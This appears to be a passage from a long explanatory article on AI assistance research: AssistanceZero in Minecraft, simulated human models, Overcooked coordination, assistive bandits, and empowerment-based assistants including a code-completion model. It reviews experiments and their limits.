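Most AI assistants learn largely by imitation, so Laidlaw and colleagues built two imitation-trained assistants for MBAG. One, the pretrained assistant, is their equivalent of an autocomplete tool such as GitHub Copilot. They had a human model build 10,000 houses, removed the plans from the recordings, and trained a network with memory to predict the builder's next action. When this network plays as the assistant, they sharpen its probabilities so that it builds mainly when it predicts the human's next action with high probability.

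They then fine-tuned this network on recordings of an experienced Minecraft player helping people build. This resembles the stage of chatbot training in which a language model learns to imitate good answers written by people. To give this method a fair chance, they tested 540 combinations of training settings, then retested the best 20 more thoroughly.

This comparison uses a different human model, which combines imitation with planning and completes more of the house by itself. It also uses a new AssistanceZero assistant trained with that model, so the numbers are not comparable with those in the previous table.

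| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitation-trained assistants saved the human four or five actions, and AssistanceZero saved 66. With AssistanceZero, the human took 179 actions, with a margin of error of 11, which is far too small to explain the gap.

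The pretrained assistant predicts what the human will do next, so by copying that prediction it can at best get to the same block slightly sooner. A good helper often does something else, such as building the other side of the roof. The pretrained assistant also has no way to weigh the benefit of a correct block against the harm of a wrong one.

The fine-tuned assistant's result is harder to interpret because the recordings of the expert helper cover only nine episodes. AssistanceZero had millions of steps of practice with a simulated human, and it could check its predictions against the plan of every training house. The comparison shows that AssistanceZero makes much better use of a simulator than these methods do of a few recordings, but not how well imitation would work with thousands of recordings of good human help.

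Neither of the imitation-trained assistants went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the next stage for most chatbots. In RLHF, people compare responses, and the system trains to produce the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues say in their lay summary that they compared their assistant with one developed using "similar techniques to ChatGPT", but that assistant had no equivalent of RLHF.

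The paper explains this omission. RLHF usually involves a single agent, whereas MBAG also has a human player who keeps acting. For language models, people typically compare two versions of the last message in a conversation. The equivalent in MBAG would be to compare two single actions, but more than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and it is unclear how anyone would judge whether moving left was more helpful than moving up. The paper adds that fine-tuning alone often gets language models close to the performance of RLHF.

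Single actions are hard to compare, but people could compare longer clips of play, in which one assistant visibly builds the right wall and another gets in the way. That would take more work, and the human player's actions would add noise to the judgements. The experiments support the claim that AssistanceZero beats pretraining and fine-tuning in this game, but they don't show how it compares with RLHF, and that will remain an open question until someone tries this.

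### The study with people

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with 16 people. Each participant built one house five times, first alone for practice and then, in varying order, under four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human player as the assistant. The houses came from the test set and were different for each participant, and none of the assistants had seen them.

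This is a within-subject design, which compares each person with themselves under different conditions. It is useful with so few participants because people differ a lot in how well they play Minecraft. But people are likely to build the same house faster on the fifth attempt than on the second. To prevent this from favouring one condition, Laidlaw and colleagues balanced the order with a Latin square, so that every condition came equally often in each position. They also didn't tell participants anything about the assistants, including whether they differed.

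Participants rated each assistant's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

AssistanceZero closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the fine-tuned assistant and the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues call it "nearly as helpful" as the expert in one place, but elsewhere they say it leaves "a sizeable gap", which fits the ratings better.

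People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). This is good evidence that the assistant's help carries over from a simulated human to real ones, which is a much harder test than unseen houses. But the measure covers only building actions, not the time people spent walking around, watching the assistant or working out what it was doing. The participants were also copying a fixed blueprint. Someone designing a house as they go might change their mind, and AssistanceZero assumes the goal stays the same throughout an episode.

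### Learning from corrections

Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would often break the other wrong ones by itself, as in the earlier example of the wall that was one row too high.

Suppose the goal head at first gives stone a probability of 0.8 along the top row, so the assistant builds it, and then the person breaks one of the blocks. Someone whose plan included that block would have little reason to break it, so the goal head raises the probability of air at that location. It also raises it along the rest of the row, because walls in the training houses are usually level. If the probability of air there reaches 0.85, breaking each remaining block has an expected reward of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, and the assistant starts removing them, even though nobody programmed a rule for this.

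The assistant could learn to treat a broken block as a correction only because the simulated human in training sometimes fixed mistakes. The evidence that this works with people is their comments and the published videos. The claim would be more precise with counts of how often a correction led to the right changes elsewhere and how often the assistant removed correct blocks.

### How far the evidence reaches

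All these results come from one game, and several of its features suit the method. The goal breaks down into 1,100 separate predictions, each building action affects one location, and the reward is a sum over locations. The search also relies on a fast simulator with exact rules. Another task would need an equally convenient way to represent the goal. MuZero, a later relative of AlphaZero, learns the rules it needs for its search, but Laidlaw and colleagues point out that it assumes that the state is fully visible and the next state is predictable, and neither is true in an assistance game.

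The human data is also limited. The imitation-based human models learned from 18 episodes by five people, who built alone in half the episodes and with the experienced helper in the other half. AssistanceZero can train indefinitely, but everything it learns about human behaviour comes from models built on these recordings. The study with 16 new people suggests that this data was enough for helping people follow a blueprint in Minecraft.

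As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the measurements. The most direct reuse is BlockAssist, a Minecraft assistant that follows the AssistanceZero setup. *Introducing BlockAssist* presents it as an open-source demonstration from Gensyn, a company that runs a shared computing network. The assistant starts with only a basic knowledge of the game's commands. After each episode, the program trains an updated version on the recording of the user's play and uploads that version to a public site. Gensyn tracks users' progress on a leaderboard but does not report whether the assistant reduces their work. BlockAssist shows that the setup can run outside a university laboratory, but it does not replicate the results.

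Other researchers have used the general approach outside Minecraft. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also fixes a model of the user and solves the resulting POMDP, but for an assistant that talks with the user. Its assistant plans with one model of the user and is then tested with a different simulated user. In the comparison with PPO, AssistanceZero was trained and tested with the same human model, so such a mismatch could not affect its score.

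## The simulated human

An assistant can learn about the goal only from the human's behaviour, so in training it learns to interpret whatever its simulated partner does. In AssistanceZero, the goal head and the human-action head both train on games that the human model played. If that model always finishes the floor before starting the walls, the assistant will learn that a wall block means the floor is complete. It will then misread a real person who starts with a wall.

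More evidence doesn't correct such a mistake. In the earlier example, the assistant expects tower builders to stack a block with probability 0.8 and wall builders with probability 0.3, so two stacked blocks raise its belief in a tower from 0.5 to 0.88. Suppose that wall builders really stack with probability 0.8 too, because they build one end to full height first. Stacked blocks are then no evidence of the goal, and the correct probability is still 0.5. The assistant expects an average reward of 2 × 0.88 − 1 = 0.76 from a block that only a tower needs, but the true average is 0. After five stacked blocks, its belief in a tower has risen to 0.99, although the correct probability is still 0.5.

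### Partners that are copies of the assistant

A designer who has no recordings of people can train an agent with copies of itself. This method, called self-play, produced the strongest Go and chess programs, but *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) argues that it suits competition much better than cooperation. In a competitive game, the agent prepares for the strongest reply, so a weaker reply can only help it. In the paper's example, the agent chooses a move that would earn 3 against a perfect opponent, and earns 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, it chooses a move that would earn 8 with a perfect partner, but earns 1, the worst possible result, when the partner makes a mistake.

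The experiment used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for a reward of 20. Both players know the goal, so the experiment tests coordination, not goal inference.

For each of five kitchens, Carroll and colleagues kept 12 to 17 recorded games by pairs of people. They split the recordings in half and trained a model on each half by behaviour cloning. One model served as a training partner, and the other, the "proxy human", took the place of a real person in the tests. One agent used PPO to learn to work with the training partner, while others learned only with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents.

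The agents trained without human data did extremely well when paired with agents like themselves. When paired with the proxy human, they struggled to match the performance of a cloned model playing in their place. The agent trained with the cloned partner did better, though not as well as an agent trained with the proxy human itself.

Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The type of agent significantly affected the reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). The agent trained with the cloned partner earned more than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01). It was ahead of both in three kitchens and roughly level with the better of them in the other two, where the cloned model imitated people poorly.

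The self-play agents failed because they had encountered only one way of working. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot. When a person decided to fill the bottom pot instead, the agents waited for that person to deliver a soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on everyone walking round in a particular direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

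A cloned partner also behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so its variety may have helped more than its resemblance to people. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, because population training should also add variety and did not solve the problem. But they acknowledge that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss, and they suggest training one agent for many kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) takes up this idea. Methods that train in a single kitchen failed in 100 new ones, where CECP, which varies both kitchens and partners, did better than its predecessor, CEC.

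Training with a cloned partner is not enough by itself either. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that even agents trained this way get stuck in the simplest kitchen when a person does something slightly unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters. The agents stand in a corner, or pick up the same onion and put it down again, although they could easily make another soup.

In a version of Overcooked with tomatoes, the partner can also have a preference that the agent doesn't know. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes, even though tomato soup takes many extra moves. An agent trained only with partners that maximized the game's reward had seen only onion soup, and it spoiled the tomato soup. This is closer to an assistance problem. Training needs human models that differ in what they want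 as well as in how they move around the kitchen.

### From perfect players to recorded ones

The simplest human model can be built without recordings, by solving the game for each goal as if the person were working alone and assuming that people always take the best action. This model gives every mistake a probability of zero. If a person who wants a wall misplaces one block, Bayes' rule permanently excludes the wall as a possible goal.

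A noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational, allows for mistakes but makes costly ones less likely:

π_H(a | s, θ) ∝ exp( β · Q(s, a; θ) ).

Q is the return the person can expect after action a, and β measures how reliably they choose well. If one action is worth 3 and another 2, a person with β = 1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. With β = 5 this rises to 99 per cent, and with β = 0 the person chooses at random. Training a policy by PPO with a bonus for randomness gives approximately this model. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one human model for MBAG this way and another with AlphaZero. Both models learned from the reward to build houses alone, with the plan visible.

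The formula treats mistakes as independent, whereas real people have habits, misunderstand things and repeat the same error. Behaviour cloning captures some of this by training a model on recorded play to predict a person's action from the state and the goal. But a small error can take the model into a situation that no recorded player was in, where it is more likely to make another. For chat assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest prompting a language model to act as the user.

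Their final type of human model, piKL, adds a search to a cloned policy. It uses the same scoring rule as AssistanceZero's search, with the cloned model's probabilities in place of the policy head's. The simulated human can see the plan, so the search can calculate the true reward. A large value of the rule's constant c keeps the choice close to what the recorded people would do, while a small one favours reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values:

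| c | Cross entropy with people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28 | 82% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 75% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 65% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Cross entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each recorded action. The simulated human uses c = 30 because, at that setting, it predicts people nearly as well as at c = 50 and builds at a speed closer to people's.

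### Eight simulated builders

From the 18 episodes recorded by five people, Laidlaw and colleagues trained three cloned models: one on the half where people built alone, one on the half where they had a helper, and one on everything. They built a piKL model on top of each. With the two reward-based models, this gives eight:

| Human model | Cross entropy, people alone | Cross entropy, people with a helper | House after 10 minutes | House after 20 minutes |
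|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Cloned, alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Cloned, with helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Cloned, all data | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, with helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all data | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

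A cross entropy of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.89), or about 15 per cent, for the action the person took. That is quite good in a game with thousands of actions. The PPO model's 12.23 corresponds to about 1 in 200,000. Guessing uniformly among 20,000 actions would score 9.9, so the PPO model predicts people's actions worse than uniform guessing does. It has learned one efficient way to build a house and gives almost no probability to the others.

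The cloned models have the opposite weakness. They predict single actions best but finish about half as much of the house as people do in ten minutes, probably because their errors accumulate. Adding search nearly removes this gap and raises the cross entropy only slightly. A model can therefore predict the next action well but imitate a whole episode poorly, and an assistant needs a model that does both well.

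The cloned model trained on all the data predicted people better than the specialized models did, even in the situations they were trained for. With only nine episodes in each half, the amount of data apparently mattered more than how well it matched the situation. The best cloned model predicted less well without memory, and its cross entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that memory lets one model represent players of different skill, because it can infer from the first few moves what kind of player it is imitating. Using memory departs from their formal definition, in which the human's action depends only on the current state and the goal.

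They then trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight, for 100 episodes per pair. Most assistants reduced the human's work without reducing how much of the house got built. Those trained with piKL models did best on both measures, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. One plausible reason is that a near-perfect builder rarely has to correct anything, so an assistant trained with it gets little practice interpreting corrections.

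This comparison favours assistants trained with cloned or piKL models, because six of the eight test partners come from the same 18 recordings. A stricter test would use partners based on different people. In the study with 16 people, the AssistanceZero assistant had trained with the piKL model built on all the data, and no participant played with an assistant trained with another human model. So there is good evidence that this model was adequate for training, but no direct evidence from people that it was better than plain cloning.

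### Someone who is still finding out what they like

All these models assume that the person knows the goal, but someone rearranging a desk may discover which arrangement suits them only by trying several. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a row of four slot machines, or "arms". Each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise 0, and neither player knows the probabilities at the start. In each of 50 rounds, the person suggests an arm, and the assistant sees the suggestion and pulls an arm of its choice. Only the person sees the payment.

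If the person already knew the best arm and only slipped occasionally, the assistant could always pull the arm the person had suggested most often and make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the game lasted. This rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning which arm is best. Suppose the person always suggests the arm with the best record, and a good arm happens to pay nothing at first. The person goes back to a mediocre arm, the assistant concludes from the repeated suggestions that this arm is best, and neither tries the good arm again.

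Chan and colleagues trained assistants with PPO and a recurrent network, using five simulated learners. They then tested each assistant with every learner. The table gives the change in total reward compared with the learner playing alone:

| Learner | Assistant trained with this learner | Assistant trained with "mostly picks the best so far" | Assistant trained with a person who knows the best arm |
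|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly picks the best arm so far | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learner | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

The assistant in the last column, which assumed that people know what they want, made four of the five learners worse off. But an assistant could help without an exact model of the learner. One trained with the simple learner in the middle column helped all four imperfect learners, while one trained with the near-optimal learner harmed most of them. As in MBAG, the most capable simulated human was not the best one to train with.

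The "win-stay, lose-shift" learner benefits most from help. It plays poorly alone because it leaves a good arm after a single loss, but its suggestions reveal every reward to the assistant. If it suggests the arm that was just pulled, the reward was 1, and if it suggests another, the reward was 0. The assistant can then work out the best strategy as if it had seen the rewards itself. With help, this learner lost 3.5 points compared with always pulling the best arm, close to the 3.2 lost by the best player without help. Across 12 variants of the learners, those whose early suggestions contained more information about the best arm lost less with assistance (r = −0.82).

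In another version, the assistant chose each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person play. It learned to try all the arms first so that the person could learn their rewards, then watch what the person chose and pull that arm itself. An assistant trained with someone who already knew the best arm skipped the first stage. These results involve only simulated learners and a game in which one choice doesn't affect the next, so they don't show which kind of learner real people resemble.

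### Advice for someone with unknown biases

Even people who know what they want can be wrong about how to get it. De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2023), treat both the goal and the person's biases as hidden. They have in mind someone like an architect who knows the trade but has a new client and has never solved this particular problem, so the assistant has no earlier recordings to infer the goal from. The assistant can only recommend an action, and the person decides whether to take it.

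Their human model has two stages. The person first chooses an action a by a noisily rational rule, and then compares it with the advice a′. They switch to the advice with probability

1 / (1 + exp( −β · (Q̂(a′) − Q̂(a)) )),

where Q̂ is what the person believes each action is worth, which may be wrong. Suppose β = 1 and the person's own action is worth 5. If they correctly see that the advice is worth 6, they accept it with probability 0.73. If a bias makes them value it at 4, the probability falls to 0.27. A rejection may therefore mean that the assistant has misjudged the goal or that the person has misjudged the advice.

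To separate these explanations, the assistant keeps a joint belief over goals and biases. It plans with a version of Monte Carlo tree search that draws one goal and one set of biases at the start of each simulation. If people with different biases would react differently to a recommendation, the assistant can make it partly to see how the person reacts.

De Peuter and Kaski tested this with simulated people who had to plan a day trip or manage a shop's stock under uncertain demand. Their assistant earned the person more reward than one that first learned the goal and then took over the decisions. It also did better than one that ignored the person's biases. Letting the assistant act as well as advise increased the reward further, but weakened the protection that comes from leaving every decision to the person.

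The method requires someone to list the possible kinds of bias in advance. De Peuter and Kaski cite earlier work showing that people's goals can't always be distinguished from their biases by behaviour alone. If the assistant allows for every possible bias, any behaviour is compatible with any goal. In their experiments, the simulated people followed the same general kind of model that the assistant used, which makes goals and biases easier to distinguish than they would be with real people.

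### A human who adapts and teaches

A fixed human model can react to what the assistant does. For example, a cloned model with memory may wait while the assistant finishes a wall, if the recorded players did that. But a fixed model's rule for reacting stays the same however the assistant behaves, whereas real people learn what a particular assistant is like and change their behaviour to suit it.

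Carroll and colleagues saw this in the smallest kitchen. The self-play agents kept to one route to the serving counter even when a person was in the way, and people learned to keep clear of it. Training with a human model gave a smaller advantage over self-play with real people than in simulation, and they guess that this is partly because people worked around the self-play agents' habits. The agent trained with the cloned model couldn't learn to take advantage of a partner who adapts, because it had never trained with one.

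The piKL models in MBAG plan as if the assistant will do nothing, so they never choose a block for what the assistant could learn from it. Malik and colleagues' recipe experiments showed how much such teaching can help when both players expect it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a way to compute an assistant for a person who teaches, which they call Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response. "Pedagogic" means that the person chooses actions to teach, and "pragmatic" means that the robot interprets them that way. In each time step the person acts, the robot updates its belief, and then the robot replies. The method needs one round of reasoning about the other player:

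1. Work out how a person with each goal would act if they were alone.
2. Model a simple robot that interprets people this way. It usually gives the reply with the highest expected value, but sometimes chooses a worse one.
3. Work out what a person who anticipates this simple robot would do for each goal.
4. Build the real robot, which interprets people as in step 3.

Their example is the one with two stacked blocks from the beginning, in which the first shape needs two more blocks at the side and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one −1. If the robot initially gives the first shape a probability of 0.25, and the simple robot's β is 1, their formulas give these values:

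| Person's move | Simple robot's belief in the first shape | Chance that it replies at the side | Expected reward if the person wants the first shape | Expected reward if the person wants the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | 0 | 0.88 | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the first shape does better placing a block at the side, and someone who wants the second does better placing it on top. The real robot can therefore take a block at the side as a sign that the person wants the first shape, and add another block there.

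The person's moves are signals only because the simple robot sometimes replies badly. If it always gave its best reply, it would finish the second shape whatever the person did. Each person would then expect the same reward from both moves, so neither would be a signal. As the simple robot becomes more reliable, the difference in expected reward shrinks, and the person must choose more carefully for the signal to stay clear. With the values in the table, a block at the side raises the real robot's belief in the first shape to only 0.40 if the person's β is 1, but to 0.86 if β is 5.

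Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this pair of policies is optimal for the whole game, with perfectly rational players, under two conditions. Each goal must have its own signalling moves that no other goal shares, and using them must leave the person no worse off than if the robot had known the goal from the start. The paperclip example fails the second condition, because making one of each leaves the person 0.02 worse off. MBAG fails the first, because some 20,000 actions are too few for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses to have its own signal.

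The experiments are calculations, without human participants, for the two-shape example over a range of starting beliefs and values of β. They confirm that a sufficiently rational person can signal the first shape even when the robot gives it a probability of only 0.01.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the resulting robot "corrigible", a word that usually describes a machine that lets people correct it or switch it off. They prove a narrower property, which is that whatever the robot believes at first, the person has a move that makes it pursue the right goal, as long as that goal is on its list. The proof doesn't cover stopping the robot or changing how it works.

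It also relies on the person using the signals. Suppose the starting probability is 0.25 and people are perfectly rational but act as if alone. The simple robot then builds the wrong shape whenever they want the first one, which is 25 per cent of the time. The pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape when they want the second one and happen to place a block at the side, which they do half the time, so it goes wrong in 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5 per cent of cases. It therefore does worse than the simple robot with people who don't teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to such concerns that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do. In the example, a person can get either shape from it, but has to discover which move produces which. An experiment with real participants would be needed to find out how quickly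 people discover this.

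## Helping without inferring the goal

All the assistants described so far treat a person's actions as evidence about a goal, so they can pursue the wrong goal if they misread them. Some researchers avoid this risk with an assistant that doesn't guess the goal, but tries to keep as many outcomes as possible within the person's reach and leaves the choice to them. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone facing a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or move the objects aside and let them walk.

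### What a person's actions can change

Empowerment measures how much influence a person's actions can have on later states. In a state s, it is

E(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S′ | s),

where A is the person's next few actions, S′ is the state that follows them, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions reveals about the later state. The maximum runs over all the ways the person could choose actions, so the result depends on what they could do and not on what they want. If each action has a certain outcome, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach.

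A person is in a room with an open door to the east and a door to the west that is blocked by a heavy box. In one step, the person can stay, go east or try to go west. With the box in the way, trying to go west has the same result as staying, so there are two possible outcomes and the person's empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the assistant moves the box, there are three possible outcomes and empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The assistant can tell that moving the box helps without knowing which door the person wants. Adding another door to the same place as the east door would not increase empowerment. If the box is gone but the west door sticks half the time, empowerment is about 1.17 bits, because the person's choice only partly determines where they end up.

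### Where goal inference got stuck

Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference on a small grid. Blocks surround a simulated person who is trying to reach a goal square, and only the assistant can move them. One version of the goal-inference assistant considers two squares, including the right one. Another considers two squares but not the right one, and a third considers every square. Each assistant played 100 trials from each starting position. The table gives the success rate and, for successful trials, the average number of steps:

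| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.9 steps |
| Infers it from two squares | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Infers it, right square missing | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers it from every square | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

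Goal inference works best when the list of goals is short and correct. In the failed trials, the goal-inference assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither made progress. The empowerment assistant would have moved that block, because a person with a block next to them can reach fewer squares.

This is a fair reason for caution about incomplete lists of goals, but the failures with the full list are weaker evidence about goal inference in general. An assistant that used its belief about the goal to plan would have a reason not to cover a square that might be the goal. If it also expected people to stop beside a blocked goal, it could learn something about the goal from where a person waits.

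### A cheaper measure

In the grid, Du and colleagues estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of actions and counting the different end states. This is too slow for an assistant that learns while a person plays, and the count is not useful in a continuous world, where nearly every end state is different. They instead simulated a few random sequences and used the variance of the end states as a proxy for empowerment.

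Variance is only a rough substitute for measuring the options a person controls. Someone who can reach positions −1 and 1 has two options with a variance of 1. If they can also reach 0, they have three options, but the variance falls to 0.67. Random disturbances raise the variance without giving the person any control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes equal noise everywhere, and NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) lists this assumption and the simple test domains as clear limitations.

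*AvE* tested the proxy in Lunar Lander with a copilot that, like Reddy and colleagues' copilot, couldn't see the landing site. It stored the pilot's last 20 commands and earned a reward for landing at the site. One version also earned a small bonus for the variance. Twenty people played 50 episodes with each version, in balanced order. *AvE* reports that they landed successfully 17 per cent of the time without the bonus and 33 per cent with it (p < 0.0001), mainly because the copilot with the bonus kept the craft slower and steadier.

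Both copilots could learn from the landing reward what the pilot's commands implied about the site, so the study shows that empowerment is a useful addition, but not that it can replace the goal. Empowerment improved participants' success more clearly than their sense of control. They rated their control 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of survey questions. Some said the steadier copilot gave them less control over moving left and right.

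### Learning to recognize influence

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) replaces the random simulations with neural networks. It also uses a different quantity, "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information between later states and the actions the person tends to take, rather than the maximum over everything the person could do.

Suppose the room has an open east door and blocked doors to the west and north. People in it try west 45 per cent of the time, east 45 per cent and north 5 per cent, and stay the other 5 per cent. Clearing either blocked door would raise ordinary empowerment to 1.58 bits, but effective empowerment would be 1.37 bits with the west door clear and 1.23 with the north door clear. The assistant should therefore clear the west door, which people try more often. It can make this choice from how people usually act, without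 knowing what this particular person wants.

The estimate comes from a matching task. A network sees a state and both players' actions, and has to pick out the state that really followed some steps later from a batch of others. A second network does the same without seeing the person's action. After training, the difference between their scores for a later state s⁺ is, up to a constant,

log P(s⁺ | s, a_H, a_R) − log P(s⁺ | s, a_R).

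If the person's action made the later state much easier to predict, the action probably mattered. When the west door is clear, going west raises the probability of ending up there from 0.45 to 1, which scores log₂(1/0.45) = 1.15 bits. The assistant uses this score as its reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Myers and colleagues prove a link to what people want. If people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, every state is reachable and the horizon is long enough, then

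J ≥ (e/β) · √E,

where J is the person's average reward, E is the effective empowerment and β is how reliably they choose well. This guarantees a minimum, not the best possible reward, and the guarantee gets weaker as the person gets more reliable. The first assumption is also a strong one. Almost nobody in Minecraft wants a random jumble of blocks, but an even spread would give jumbles as much weight as houses.

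On the grid with two blocks, the new method and *AvE* did about equally well. With five to ten blocks, the new method did much better, while *AvE* did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then used three Overcooked kitchens with a cloned human model as the partner. These are the average rewards:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random moves |
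|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen, but reward inference was a weak baseline. It did no better than random moves in two of the three kitchens, and far worse in Cramped Room. The players also always want the same thing, soup. The result shows a helper can be useful in Overcooked without a model of the reward, but it doesn't show how such a helper compares with good goal inference when people want different things. Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people.

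### A coding assistant that stops early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to code completion. Coding assistants often suggest a large block of code, which the programmer accepts and then has to fix where the assistant guessed wrong. To avoid this, the paper's method, Empower, trains a language model to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

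Each training example starts with a finished program cut at a random point. A language model that hasn't seen the programming problem then estimates how likely the real continuation is, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above 2^(−η). If the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30, the first four have a combined probability of 0.89, and the fifth lowers it to 0.27. With η = 0.32, the limit is 0.80, so the training example stops after four tokens.

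Predictability limits empowerment because an action can't carry more information about the future than its own unpredictability. Typing predictable code therefore gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant might as well do it. But unpredictable code doesn't always give the programmer much influence, since a variable's name can be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does.

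Empower has no explicit model of the programmer's goal, but predicting code still involves some guessing about what the programmer wants, and the assistant's prompt even includes an instruction to infer this. MBAG's pretrained assistant is similar in this respect, and it saved the human very little work. Predicting the next action can save more work in coding, because a programmer can accept a whole line with one keystroke.

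Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competition problems, using language models to simulate the programmers. With Empower, a Llama assistant and a Gemma programmer solved 17.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 7.0 per cent for the best alternative. They don't report how many the simulated programmer solved alone, so the result doesn't show how much any of the assistants helped.

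According to the abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Empower's average gain over an assistant fine-tuned in the usual way was 192 per cent, but the detailed results don't support this as an average. Empower's average gain over an assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens was 117 per cent with one simulated programmer and 98 per cent with the other. Only one of the six pairings came close to 192 per cent. The figure is not in the abstract of the later conference version.

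Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained model that wrote at most 20 tokens at a time. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. After a pilot, Ellis and colleagues set η to 4 for this study. This lowered the limit from 0.80 to about 0.06 and allowed much bolder suggestions.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
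| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). But the numbers work out to about 17 accepted suggestions per person from Empower and 21 from the untrained model. The untrained model's suggestions were also nearly twice as long, so Empower probably wrote less of the final code. People liked an assistant that interrupted them less and was right more often, but Ellis and colleagues don't report whether it helped people finish sooner or solve more of the problem. They also note that competition problems differ from everyday programming.

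### When more options are worse

People often want to give up options, and an assistant that maximizes their options might try to stop them. Myers and colleagues call this perhaps the main risk of their approach, and give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. Du and colleagues saw a small version of this problem in Lunar Lander. When they gave too much weight to the bonus for keeping options open, the copilot hovered and kept the pilot from landing.

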